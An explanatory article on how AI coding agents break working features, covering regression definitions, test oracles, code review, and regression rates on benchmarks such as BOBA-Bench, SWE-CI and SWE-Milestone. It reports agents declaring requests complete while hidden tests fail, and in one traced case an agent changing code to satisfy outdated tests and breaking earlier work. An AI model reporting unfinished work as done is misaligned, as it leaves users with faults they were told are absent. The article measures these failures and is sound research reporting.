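# How Regressions from AI Coding Agents Create Testing Work for People

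## What a regression is, and three ways to catch one

A regression is a change to a program that breaks something that used to work. Programmers have always caused regressions, usually while adding a feature, fixing a bug or doing something else. Coding agents now do much of that work. A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase (the files that make up a program), edits it, runs commands and reports when it considers a request done. The requested change often works, but it may have broken something else, so somebody has to check the rest of the program.

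### From request to "done"

A coding agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that carries out the model's instructions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two interact in Codex, OpenAI's agent. The program combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools into a prompt, which it sends to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the program runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One request can take hundreds of these rounds, which end when the model returns a message, typically a sentence saying what it has added or fixed.

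Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the same cycle into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. Verifying mostly means running tests, including tests the agent has just written, so the agent is judging its own work when it decides it is done. In the like button example in Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and hands back "something it believes works", and the user then checks it by hand. Users can also set a more definite stopping condition, such as a number of passing tests, and a second model then sends the agent back to work until it meets the condition, but this helps only with what the user thought to include.

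An agent can report a request as done even though the work fails hidden tests, which researchers use to grade the work and the agent never sees. This is a silent miss, and it is common. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents add features to a codebase in stages. Of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing, only 52.7% also passed the hidden tests for the new feature. A regression is a different kind of failure, because the agent may have fully completed the request.

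### An invoice that comes out 0.01 short

Take an invoicing program that works out 20% tax on each line of an invoice and rounds it to two decimals before adding up. Three items at 0.99 cost 2.97, the tax is three times 0.20, and the total is 3.57. The owner asks an agent to add discount codes. To fit them in, the agent rewrites the calculation of the total, and the new version rounds the tax once, on the sum. Now the tax on 2.97 is 0.594, which rounds to 0.59, and the total is 3.56. The discount codes work. The old totals are wrong, though only on some invoices:

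| Items at 0.99, one per line | Total, tax rounded per line | Total, tax rounded once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 2.38 | 2.38 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 3.56 |
| 10 | 11.90 | 11.88 |

Anyone who checks the new version with a one-line or two-line invoice of this kind will find nothing.

Either way of rounding would be defensible in a new program. Here, 3.56 is a fault because the program used to produce 3.57 and nobody asked for that to change. If the owner had requested a single rounding, 3.56 would be correct and the old expectation would be out of date. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) allow for this in their experiments by retiring the tests for the old behavior when a later change by the original developers deliberately redefines it.

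Researchers who count regressions need a stricter definition, usually one based on tests. In *SWE-CI*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) say a regression occurs when a change causes a previously passing test to fail. By that rule, the invoice fault counts only if some test happens to include an invoice with three lines. *StatePortal* (2026) covers defects that the rule misses because every existing test still passes, even though anybody could see them on the screen, like a game object passing through a wall. *EvoWeb* (2026) re-ran old tests on web applications after later requests and found that 5.2% of the tests that had passed no longer did. Of the tests that had failed earlier, 71% showed no improvement, but these aren't evidence of regressions because they hadn't passed before. An automated judge gave the verdicts, so some of the apparent breakages are probably noise.

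The problem was familiar by the 1970s. Brooks (1975), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, put the chance that fixing one defect introduces another at 20 to 50 percent. He gave no data for the range, but explained that a defect appears as a local failure while its causes and effects often extend through the whole system. The person repairing it, who usually did not write the code, fixes only the visible part. Belady and Lehman (1976), in *A model of large program development*, studied successive releases of IBM's OS/360 operating system and proposed as a law that a system's disorder "increases with time, unless specific work is executed to maintain or reduce it". The condition matters because it means that decay happens when nobody does the upkeep. Lehman kept it in *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited*, but Chen and colleagues omit it when they cite his laws as showing that quality inherently degrades.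 Part of the upkeep is checking for regressions, which can be done in three ways.

### Running automated tests

An automated test is a small program that runs the software on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) breaks a test into the input, the program under test, the output and the test oracle, which determines the correct result. For the invoice, the input is three lines at 0.99 and the oracle is 3.57. A project's tests together form its test suite. Many teams use continuous integration, in which a server runs the suite every time somebody submits a change to the shared code, so that they see any failing test before the change reaches users.

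Two labels describe what a test can reveal about a particular change. Write S₀ for the code before the change and S₁ for the code after the developers' own correct version of it. For a test T, Pan and colleagues define:

- fail-to-pass: T(S₀) = fail and T(S₁) = pass
- pass-to-pass: T(S₀) = pass and T(S₁) = pass

A grader then runs both kinds of test on the agent's version. Fail-to-pass tests check whether the agent delivered what the user asked for, and pass-to-pass tests check whether it broke anything that already worked. *StatePortal* points out that these labels depend on which two versions are being compared, so the same test can be fail-to-pass for one change and pass-to-pass for the next. In the invoicing program, the agent's version passes a fail-to-pass test of the discount codes but fails a pass-to-pass test that expects 3.57. *TensorBench* (2026), which sets agents tasks on a framework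 for numerical computing, recorded 19 such failures for one agent, Codex 5.5. In each case, every test the agent had added passed, but an existing test failed. However, if the invoicing suite contained only one-line and two-line invoices, the agent's version would pass every test.

Tests are easy to repeat now that computing time is plentiful. When it was scarce, the OS/360 programmers shared sixteen machines and hoped for four runs a day. Brooks held that in theory one should rerun every earlier test after each fix, but he called the practice very costly. Today most of the work is in writing the tests, keeping them up to date, and above all knowing the right answers, which testers call the oracle problem.

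Mughal and Bilal sort oracles by where their authority comes from, which matters a great deal for regressions. An oracle can come from a written specification, such as a sentence in the manual stating that the program rounds tax per line. It can also come from an earlier version of the program, by running both versions on the same invoice and comparing 3.57 with 3.56. That comparison needs no specification, but it flags intended changes along with accidental ones, and somebody must tell them apart. Finally, an oracle can come from the current code, by recording what the program does today. This kind catches later changes but treats any existing bug as correct behavior. If someone records it before the agent's edit, it holds 3.57 and exposes the regression. If they record it afterwards, it holds 3.56 and creates a fault-enforcing test, which passes on the faulty code and fails once somebody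 repairs it. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) examines how language models come to write such tests.

### Reading the change

Code review means judging a change by reading it, normally as a list of the lines the author added and removed. It takes attention from someone who knows the program, and it takes more when the change is larger or when the reader has to keep more of the surrounding code in mind.

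Teams review code mainly to find defects, and they find fewer than they expect. Bird and Bacchelli found this at Microsoft, where they observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers and sorted hundreds of review comments for *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) collects figures from other projects. Of more than 1,400 changes that reviewers prompted in two open-source projects, 75% concerned maintainability (how easy the code is to read and modify) and 25% concerned what the program does. In 54% of the reviews in a study of Mozilla, reviewers missed bugs in changes they approved. These figures come from people reviewing other people's code, so they provide little direct evidence of how well people review an agent's code.

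How easily a reader can spot a fault depends on how much code it involves. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared security defects that reviewers of Google's Chromium OS caught with ones they missed. Reviewers tended to catch faults they could understand from a few lines, such as a miscalculated buffer size. They tended to miss faults that show up only when the code runs, such as poor input checking, and faults that require understanding code far from the change.

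The rounding fault lies somewhere in between. It is entirely in the few lines that compute the total, so a reviewer who knows that the business rounds tax per line could spot it in seconds, but one who doesn't would see a shorter, tidier calculation. The agent's change also mixes a new feature with a rewrite of old code, and *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* warns that mixed changes make it easier for a reviewer to overlook the part that matters. But reading code can uncover problems that hours of ordinary use would not, such as a security hole that only an attacker would trigger, or code so tangled that the next change will be risky.

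### Trying the software

The third way to catch a regression is to use the program and watch what happens. For a web page, Anthropic's steps are to start the application, open the page in a browser, click the new control, confirm that it does what it should, take a screenshot before and after, and look for new error messages. Anthropic wrote these steps for an agent, so the tester need not be a person. Behavioral testing means judging software by running it and watching what it does, whether a person or a program runs it, so the term includes automated tests but not code review.

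A person trying the software needs no prepared list of right answers. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues call the human the final source of oracle information (knowledge of whether the software is behaving correctly) when automated methods fall short, because people bring expectations, norms and knowledge of the field that nobody has written down. Someone who sees a character walk through a wall knows that it is wrong. Belady and Lehman argued that testing is limited by the testers' own view of the program, and that releasing it inevitably reveals new faults because users do things the testers did not foresee.

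But checking by hand takes a person's attention again after every change. *A Survey on Test Oracles* describes people who judge test runs as slow, costly and prone to error, and automated oracles as usually faster, cheaper and much more reliable. In the invoice example, a tester who creates an invoice for three items and sees 3.56 will very likely miss the error, because 3.56 looks like a plausible total. To notice it, the tester would have to remember the old figure or work out the tax by hand. People are good at seeing that a button does nothing or that a page has lost its menu, but a test that checks for 3.57 is much better at catching small errors in plausible numbers.

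### How much of the testing falls to people

The human testing burden is the hours people spend running software and judging whether it still works after changes. The human share of testing is the fraction of the behavioral testing a project needs that is done by people. The burden equals this share times the total testing need, measured in the hours people would take to do all of it, provided they work at a constant pace.

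People's share of testing and their burden in hours can move in opposite directions. Suppose a project needs 100 hours of behavioral testing a month and people do 50 of them. Agents then speed up development so much that the need grows to 1,000 hours, and machines do all but 100. The human share has dropped from 50% to 10%, but the burden has doubled from 50 hours to 100. Machines can therefore be taking over a team's testing while its people have more testing to do.

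Neither quantity includes the time people spend writing tests. Cem Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* asks how to specify a test so that a junior tester or a computer can run it and correctly tell whether the program passed. This is easy for the invoice. A developer works out 3.57 once and writes it into a test, and a machine repeats the comparison after every change as long as the rule stays the same. A bookkeeper who creates a few invoices by hand and looks them over is doing human testing, and has to repeat it after every update.

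## How often coding agents break working features

How often coding agents break working features depends on what one counts. In one experiment, researchers gave ten recent models series of twenty requests. The models broke a previously passing test on about one request in forty, but about one series in three included at least one such break. Each rate below therefore includes its unit, which may be a single request, a series of requests or a stretch of a project's history.

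### Per request and per chain

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) ran the experiment on BOBA-Bench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with automatic grading) of 280 request chains. Each chain has 20 requests, and each request builds on the code the previous one left. The chains come from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects.

To make the requests, the researchers went through each project's history and grouped consecutive changes until each group included changes to both the program and its tests. They used a group as a request if its new tests failed before the developers' changes and passed after them. A language model then wrote the agent's instructions from those tests, the developers' notes and any linked bug reports, without seeing the developers' code. Most requests are modest, with a median of 73 lines changed by the developers, three files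 affected and 493 words of instructions.

An agent receives the 20 requests one at a time, each in a fresh conversation, so the code is its only record of the earlier work. It can edit the code, run the program and write tests, and it submits when it considers the request done. A separate grader then runs the hidden tests for this request and all earlier ones, and records any silent miss or regression. The agent doesn't see these results, and the next request starts from the same code, even if that code is broken.

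Each model attempted every chain eight times, for a total of 22,400 runs. A run completes its chain if every hidden test passes at the end, even if the agent broke something and later repaired it. Strict completion also requires that every request passed its own tests on submission and that no passing test ever broke. The regression rate is the share of runs in which a passing test broke at any point.

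| Model (release in 2026) | Chains completed | Strictly completed | Chains with a regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | 51.5% | 38.2% | 40.5% |
| GLM-5.3 (August) | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (August) | 51.1% | 40.9% | 30.1% |
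| GPT-6.1 Sol (September) | 50.3% | 37.6% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 45.2% | 33.3% | 42.2% |
| Kimi K3 (July) | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% |

An agent's completion rate alone is a poor guide to how often it breaks working features. Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.3 completed almost the same share of chains, but Fable 5 broke something in 40.5% of its runs and GLM-5.3 in 30.1%, a difference that someone using the software between requests would have noticed.

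The rate per request is much lower. In the ten models' first attempts, a test that had been passing failed in 1,403 of the 55,545 requests checked (2.5%). Silent misses were more common, occurring in 3,634 requests (6.5%). If each request had an independent 2.5% chance of a break, 40% of twenty-request runs would have at least one. The actual average for first attempts was 35%, presumably because some runs had several breaks.

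In 1,153 of the 1,403 requests with a regression (82%), the requested change passed all its own hidden tests, so a user who tried only the new feature would most likely have found nothing wrong. To catch the regressions, the user would have had to re-test all the old features after every request, even though those features would have been intact about 39 times out of 40.

### Why 95% and 66 to 84% can both be right

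Cuadron and Gupta state that agents complete 95% of requests "taken one at a time", but the same models completed only 66% to 84% of the requests within the chains. Part of this gap comes from the way the grader counts, so the gap overstates how much worse agents get as a chain goes on.

The two figures come from tests that start with different code. The ten models succeeded on average 94.5% of the time when they attempted single requests on the developers' own code, which was known to be correct. The 95% figure probably comes from this result. In a chain, each request starts from the code the agent has produced so far.

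The grader also counts old failures against later requests. It marks a request as complete only if that request's tests pass, along with any tests from earlier requests that were still failing when the request began. If an agent misses request 11 of 20, never repairs it and does everything else correctly, the grader marks requests 11 to 20 as incomplete and reports 50% completion, even though the agent did 19 requests correctly. Counting only the requests up to and including the first broken test in each chain raises the range to 77–89%.

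The gap comes partly from how results are counted and partly from requests failing more often when the existing code is already faulty. The 66% to 84% is best read as the share of requests after which everything asked for so far was working. This is useful for judging the state of a program, but misleading as a measure of how well an agent handles the next request.

### Per stretch of project history

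SWE-CI, which Chen and colleagues released in March 2026, uses longer tasks. In each of its 100 tasks, an agent starts from one version of a real Python project and works towards a later one. The tasks come from 68 projects, each with at least three years of active maintenance and more than 500 GitHub stars, which count the users who have bookmarked a project.

Two agents running on the same model work in rounds, up to a maximum of 20. In each round, one agent, the architect, looks at the tests that fail now but pass in the later version, and writes up to five requirements. The other, the programmer, changes the code to meet them. The benchmark's software then runs the tests.

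After each round, Chen and colleagues calculate how far the agent has come, which they call the normalized change. Write P(S) for the number of tests that a version S passes, S₀ for the starting version and S₁ for the developers' later version. The normalized change a(S) is then:

- (P(S) − P(S₀)) / (P(S₁) − P(S₀)), if S passes at least as many tests as S₀
- (P(S) − P(S₀)) / P(S₀), if it passes fewer

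If the starting version passes 200 tests and the developers' later version passes 250, an agent whose code passes 240 scores 40/50, or 0.8. An agent whose code passes only 190 scores −10/200, or −0.05. The scale runs from −1, when every test that used to pass now fails, to 1, when the agent's code passes as many tests as the developers' later version.

EvoScore combines the rounds into a weighted average. With a₁ to aₙ as the normalized changes after rounds 1 to n, it is:

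EvoScore = (γa₁ + γ²a₂ + … + γⁿaₙ) / (γ + γ² + … + γⁿ)

When the weight γ is 1, this is the plain average. A larger γ makes later rounds count more, on the reasoning that code that is easy to maintain should still score well in late rounds. An agent that scores 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 over three rounds and one that scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 both average 0.6. With γ at 2, the improving agent gets 0.69 and the declining one 0.51.

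Neither formula measures regressions, because both use only the total number of passing tests. In the example above, an agent that fixes 45 tests and breaks 5 ends with 240 passing tests, the same as one that fixes 40 and breaks none. So Chen and colleagues also report a zero-regression rate, the share of tasks in which no passing test broke in any round. Most of the 20 models they tested had a rate below 0.25, and only two, both from the Claude Opus series, were above 0.5.

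The figure of 233 days, which retellings often get wrong, is the average time between the two versions in the original project's history. No agent worked or was tested for that long. The developers made an average of 71 commits (saved changes) in that time, and the agents had at most 20 rounds to get from the earlier version to the later one.

A zero-regression rate below 0.25 means that a model broke something in more than three quarters of its tasks. The claim that 75% of models break working code is therefore also mistaken, because it confuses a share of tasks with a share of models. Regressions became more frequent over the rounds for 12 of the 20 models, which is 60% rather than 75%. If each model were equally likely to show an increase or a decrease, at least 12 would show an increase about a quarter of the time.

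The rates also reflect an unusual restriction: Chen and colleagues let the programmer read the existing tests but not run any. Running tests is the easiest way to catch a regression before handing over the work. SWE-CI therefore shows how often models cause regressions when they can't run tests. Agents that can run the test suite would probably do better, though the experiment can't show by how much.

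### How the scoring rule treats a broken test

Two more benchmarks include regressions in their scores, in very different ways. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) has 48 tasks in which an agent has to bring a Python project from one release to the next, with the release notes as instructions. The average task has 81 fail-to-pass tests for the new behavior and 793 pass-to-pass tests for the old. The benchmark's Fix Rate is the share of fail-to-pass tests that the agent gets to pass, but it drops to zero if any pass-to-pass test fails.

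Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Milestone*, use 98 tasks from seven projects in five programming languages. Each task, or milestone, is a group of related changes that together serve one development goal. On average a milestone comes with 17 fail-to-pass tests and 6,218 pass-to-pass tests. The score has two parts:

- recall = tests fixed / tests that needed fixing
- precision = (tests fixed + 1) / (tests fixed + tests broken + 1)

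The score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either part is low.

The choice of rule can reverse a ranking. Take a change that ought to make 17 failing tests pass, and three agents that attempt it:

| What the agent did | SWE-CI, normalized change | SWE-EVO, Fix Rate | SWE-Milestone, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 17, broke 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.97 |
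| Fixed 17, broke 17 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Fixed 8, broke none | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.64 |

SWE-EVO's rule ranks the agent that did half the job and broke nothing first of the three, but SWE-Milestone's ranks it last, slightly behind an agent that broke as many tests as it fixed. Which ranking is right depends on how much work it takes to find and repair the damage, and none of the formulas here includes that work.

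A strict rule also hides why an agent scored badly. A Fix Rate of zero can mean that the agent broke one of 793 tests or that it achieved nothing, so Fix Rate can't serve as a regression rate. The SWE-EVO abstract gives 25% as the highest share of tasks that any model fully resolved, but the results table lists GLM-4.7 at 39.6%. GLM-4.7 reached that figure with one of the two agent programs that Le and colleagues tried and 4.2% with the other, so its score depended heavily on the software around it.

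SWE-Milestone is more informative about regressions because it reports precision separately. The highest precision of any combination of model and agent program was 37.8%, for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, which roughly means that breakages outnumbered fixes. This may exaggerate how much worse the result is than the BOBA-Bench rates, because more than 6,000 old tests check each milestone, and a single edit that prevents the program from starting can break thousands of them. Precision counts failed tests, but a person would care more about the number of separate faults.

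Deng and colleagues also tested the models on the same milestones from two starting points. The models scored above 80% when each milestone started from the developers' code, but the best score was 38% when the agents had to build on their own earlier work. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. Because the milestones were the same, their own difficulty doesn't explain the drop.

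### Newer models break less

Comparisons between models make sense only within one benchmark, where the tasks and rules stay the same. On BOBA-Bench, the share of chains with a regression fell from 42.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 28.1% for Opus 5 and 22.9% for Opus 5.5, all released within four months of each other. OpenAI's models improved less clearly. GPT-5.6 Sol had a regression in 42.2% of chains, GPT-6 Astra in 35.1% and the later GPT-6.1 Sol in 37.8%. The last two rates are too close to tell apart.

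SWE-Milestone tested an older set of models and also found that newer models mostly did better. In Claude Code, precision rose from 28.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 37.8% for Opus 4.6, and from 18.9% for Sonnet 4.5 to 29.6% for Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's GPT 5.3-Codex reached 27.8%, up from 12.7% for GPT 5.2-Codex, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 21.6% from Gemini 3 Pro's 25.5%. SWE-EVO has only 48 tasks, too few to distinguish one generation of models from the next. Its 25% result for GPT-5.4, for example, has a margin of error from 15% to 39%.

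A team that gives its agents more work can offset a fall in the regression rate. The rate per chain dropped by almost half between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, so a team that then gave its agents twice as many requests would see about as many broken chains as before.

The trend can't be reliably extended by comparing results across benchmarks. Most models in SWE-CI avoided regressions in fewer than 25% of tasks, while the models on BOBA-Bench avoided them in 57% to 77% of chains. Some of that difference may be progress, but the programmer agent in SWE-CI could not run tests, and the projects and tasks were different. Benchmarks with more tests also detect more of the actual damage, and a typical request on BOBA-Bench has 45 pass-to-pass tests, while an average SWE-Milestone task has 6,218.

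### What could make the rates too high or too low

The projects in BOBA-Bench are small. At the start of its first chain, the median project had 424 lines of code, 97 lines of tests and 46 GitHub stars. An agent can read a whole program of that size before changing anything. Larger programs probably have more regressions because an edit can break more distant code, although they also tend to have more tests for the agent to run. The projects in SWE-EVO average 78,000 lines, but the benchmark yields no regression rate, so it can't show whether regressions are more common in larger programs.

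The benchmarks also miss any damage that no test covers, so in this respect all the rates are too low. In BOBA-Bench, 4% of requests had no pass-to-pass test at all.

In other ways, BOBA-Bench's design makes regressions more likely than they would be in an ordinary project. Ordinarily, the tests for a finished feature stay in the codebase, and the agent can run them when it works on the next one. BOBA-Bench keeps them hidden, so the agent can rely only on tests it wrote itself. In a side experiment, Cuadron and Gupta let the agent see the tests for accepted requests. For the two models with clean data, success on the next request rose by 4 to 5 points. The visible tests also revealed names and conventions that the next hidden tests relied on, so not all of the improvement came from catching regressions.

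The instructions are a more serious worry because a language model wrote them from the hidden tests. Other models checked them, but no human has reviewed them yet. If they omit something the tests require, an agent can follow them correctly and still fail. Cuadron and Gupta had two models attempt each request starting from the developers' code, and for a fifth of the requests, neither model ever succeeded. They kept these requests because the developers' code passes the tests and the reviewing models found the instructions adequate. Within the chains, agents passed these requests only 1 to 4 percentage points less often than the others, which suggests that most of them are difficult but possible.

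Some hidden tests are stricter than the instructions. AI judges examined all 4,787 failed requests from the first attempts and attributed 795 of them (17%) to tests that required more than the instructions did or contradicted them. This figure can't be used to correct the regression rate exactly, because the 795 cases include silent misses as well as regressions, and because in an earlier round two of the judges chose the same label for only 55% of failures. If the 17% applied equally to regressions, the rate per request would be about 2.1% instead of 2.5%.

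On the first attempt, all ten models failed to complete the same 44 of the 280 chains, and all ten completed the same 46 others. If the models had failed independently of each other, we would expect less than one chain in each group. Every model fails on certain requests, either because the requests are difficult or because their tests are unfair, and the pattern of failures is compatible with both explanations.

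The regression rate also depends on the program that runs the model. Cuadron and Gupta ran four of the models in three other agent programs on 58 of the chains. None of these programs completed more chains than the simple one they used for the main results, and GLM-5.3-Flash broke working tests in 36% to 62% of runs, compared with 26% in the simple program. A company that uses the same model with different tools may therefore see a different regression rate.

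The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but they would have to be off by much more for regressions not to be a problem. The best model on BOBA-Bench still broke something in more than a fifth of its chains, even though the programs were small and the requests modest.

### Real projects and human developers

Benchmarks are a substitute for measuring how often agents break software that people use. In real projects, one could count incidents, reverts (changes that a team undoes after accepting them) or bugs later traced to a particular commit. Each of these counts misses something. For instance, He and colleagues (2026) found no rise in the share of changes reverted at a firm whose developers doubled their output with AI. But a team reverts a change only if somebody notices the damage and prefers undoing the whole change to patching it. An error that leaves an invoice 0.01 short might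 never lead to a revert.

The regression rates would also be easier to interpret alongside the rate at which human programmers cause regressions when handling the same requests under the same conditions. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Cuadron and Gupta tested human developers on their tasks. A fair comparison would require programmers to start each request with no memory of the previous ones and get no feedback afterwards, as the agents on BOBA-Bench do, but few programmers work that way.

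The original developers' code can't serve as a human baseline for regressions, because the hidden tests are selected so that it passes all of them and its measured regression rate is always zero. Pass-to-pass tests must still pass after the developers' change, so they exclude any test that would have revealed an accidental break. BOBA-Bench likewise drops tests from earlier requests if the developers' later code fails them, which had removed 24.5% of those tests by the twentieth request. Most of these failures probably reflect deliberate changes of behavior, but the filter would also remove evidence of any regressions by the developers.

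Brooks's 20 to 50 percent is no better as a baseline for the agents' 2.5% of requests, because he meant any defect that followed a repair, whether or not a test revealed it. These benchmarks show that agents regularly break working features, but not whether people would break more or fewer doing the same work.

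## Why the breakage happens and how it builds up

An agent that starts a request in a new conversation has no memory of its earlier work, so it has to infer from the code which existing behavior matters. It may then break an older feature by changing code that the feature also uses. Its checks mostly cover the new feature, so they pass, and it reports success. Work on the next request then starts from the faulty code.

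### How an agent undoes its own work

Cuadron and Gupta trace one such regression in cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. The eighth request in the chain was for three decorators, `command`, `argument` and `option`. A decorator is a label that a programmer puts above a function to register it or change how it behaves. A function with only `argument` or only `option` was still supposed to become a working command. The agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, built all of this correctly.

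The ninth request asked for a way to stack the three decorators on one function. The instructions specified that `command` would complete the registration, but not what should happen to a decorator used alone. The agent, in a new conversation, searched the project's history for older uses it should preserve. It found that the latest commit, which was its own work on request 8, had added all three decorators, and concluded that "there was no earlier decorator contract to preserve".

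The agent then rewrote `argument` and `option` so that they only stored information for `command` to collect. As a result, a function with just one of them no longer became a command. The agent tried the stacked form, saw all 41 visible tests for that part of the library pass, and reported the work complete. The hidden test for request 9 also passed, but two hidden tests from request 8 failed and were still failing at the end of the chain.

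The agent could see from the code what a lone decorator did, but not whether anyone relied on that behavior. The tests for request 8 would have shown this, but BOBA-Bench hides them from the agent. One could also read the new instructions as replacing the old behavior, and only 12 of the 24 graded attempts at this request passed. Cuadron and Gupta chose this case because it is clear, so it shows how a regression can happen but not how typical this one is.

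Their other traced case had a different cause. Claude Fable 5 was working on lkml, another Python library, and was asked only to add a function for writing lists. It ran the project's visible tests and found two that were already failing. These tests were out of date because they required a colon that an earlier request had told the agent to leave out. The agent put the colon back, which made the old tests pass but broke the work from requests 2 and 3. It repaired the damage three requests later. The benchmark created this problem by hiding the developers' corrected tests, but any team that forgets to update its tests can create it too.

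Losing the earlier conversation seems to matter. In an older set of runs, Cuadron and Gupta kept a single conversation going through each chain, and Fable 5 got through 65.7% of the chains without a failed request, compared with 36.4% when each request started a fresh conversation. GPT-6 Astra, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol also did better in a continuous conversation, by 11 to 16 percentage points. This was not a controlled comparison, so other differences between the runs may explain some of the gap. Even if a continuous conversation helps, a project that lasts for months will outgrow it.

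### Which failures come first

An AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, labeled all 4,787 failed requests from the first attempts on BOBA-Bench. For each one it read the instructions, the agent's change and a condensed record of its work, the failing tests and the developers' own code, and then chose one of 17 labels. Grouped together, the labels come out as follows:

| Judge's label | First failure in a chain | Later failures |
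|---|---|---|
| Regression | 44.0% | 19.3% |
| Part of the request not carried out | 10.6% | 15.9% |
| Wrong logic | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| New code correct but not connected to the rest | 5.4% | 7.7% |
| Other mistakes by the agent | 3.6% | 4.9% |
| Suspected fault in the test or instructions | 24.3% | 38.0% |
| No label | 1.6% | 3.6% |

The first failure in a chain is the most informative, because everything before it had worked, so the agent had inherited no faults. Regression was the most common label for these first failures for every model, with shares from 37% to 55%.

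No person checked the judge's labels, but the grader's records, which don't depend on a judge, show almost the same figure for regressions. A previously passing test broke in 44.4% of first failures, and only the new request's tests failed in the other 55.6%. Silent misses were therefore more common than regressions here too, but the judge divided them among several labels. The row for suspected test faults is the least reliable, because a second judge's re-runs reduced them to the 17% of all failures mentioned earlier.

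Agents mostly broke features they had built themselves. In 624 (85%) of the 731 first failures that included a regression, the agent broke a test for an earlier request in the same chain, typically one from three requests before. In another 103, it broke only tests that the project had from the start. BOBA-Bench hides the tests for the agent's own features but lets it run the project's original tests, so this difference doesn't show that agents are more careless with their own features than with other people's.

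### The arithmetic of a long chain

Small failure rates add up over a long chain, even if no failure makes the next one more likely. Let h be the chance that a request produces a silent miss or a regression when everything before it has worked. If h stays the same throughout, the share of chains that are still clean after n requests is:

clean share = (1 − h)ⁿ

For Claude Opus 5.5, the best model on BOBA-Bench, h is about 2.8%. After 20 requests the clean share should be 0.972 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 57%. For Opus 4.8, the weakest, h is about 6%. The formula fits what happened in the first attempts well:

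| Requests | Opus 5.5, formula | Opus 5.5, observed | Opus 4.8, formula | Opus 4.8, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86.8% | 90.7% | 73.4% | 73.6% |
| 10 | 75.3% | 75.4% | 53.9% | 52.5% |
| 15 | 65.3% | 66.4% | 39.5% | 40.7% |
| 20 | 56.7% | 55.7% | 29.0% | 27.5% |
| 50 | 24.2% | not run | 4.5% | not run |

The figures for 50 requests are extrapolations and may be too high. Opus 5.5 failed on 1.9% of the first five requests and on 3.5% of the last five, counting only chains that were still clean. If it kept failing at 3.5%, about 19% of chains would be clean after 50 requests instead of 24%.

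By the same formula, a team would need a failure rate h of about 0.2% to have a 90% chance of getting through 50 requests without a fault. That is roughly a thirteenth of Opus 5.5's rate.

### What an unnoticed fault does to the next request

The formula covers only the time until the first fault. What happens afterwards depends on whether that fault interferes with later work, which it often does.

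Pan and colleagues describe an example from python-unidiff, a library that reads lists of changes between two versions of a file. Claude Code, running the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had to add a function that reads such a list from text. The developers had wrapped the text so that the library could read it like a file. The agent instead split the text into lines, which dropped the line-ending characters. This made the hidden tests fail, and the agent did not detect the failure.

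The next task was to let the library's main class accept text as well. Starting from the developers' code, the agent wrapped the text and passed. When it started from its own code, it reused the line-splitting it had written earlier and failed. The original fault was a silent miss, not a regression, but an agent could copy faulty code left by a regression in the same way.

Cuadron and Gupta measured the effect across many chains. After silent misses, they let the agent continue as if nothing were wrong and checked whether the next request passed its own tests, without counting the inherited failure again. Because the requests that follow a failure may simply be harder, they also had three of the models attempt the same requests on the developers' code.

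| Model | Next request fails after a correct one | Next request fails after an unnoticed fault | Same requests fail on the developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.9% | 30.4% | not run |
| GLM-5.2 | 11.9% | 29.3% | not run |

The last two columns give the fairest comparison. GPT-6 Astra failed about twice as often on its own faulty code as on the developers' code, and Kimi K3 failed more than four times as often. Fable 5's difference was 8.7 points (margin of error −2.2 to 20.4), which could be due to chance. About half of Fable 5's increase in the first two columns comes from harder requests.

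Copied faults, like the one in the python-unidiff case, can't explain all the extra failures. Even when the next request did not touch the code from the failed request, the three models failed 14 to 26 percentage points more often than on the developers' code. These estimates have wide margins of error, and Cuadron and Gupta do not establish what caused the extra failures.

Access to the earlier conversation helped little at this stage. Three models attempted the next request both in the conversation where they had made the mistake and in a fresh one, and each model's failure rate differed by at most about 4 percentage points between the two. This makes sense if the agent never noticed the mistake, because the earlier conversation would then contain only a request that it had apparently finished and tested.

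Later requests also fail more often as faults accumulate. With no faults outstanding, 8% to 12% of requests failed their own tests, depending on the model. With one outstanding, 13% to 22% failed, and with five or more, 67% to 93% failed. The faults don't cause all of this increase, because chains that collect many of them also tend to contain difficult requests.

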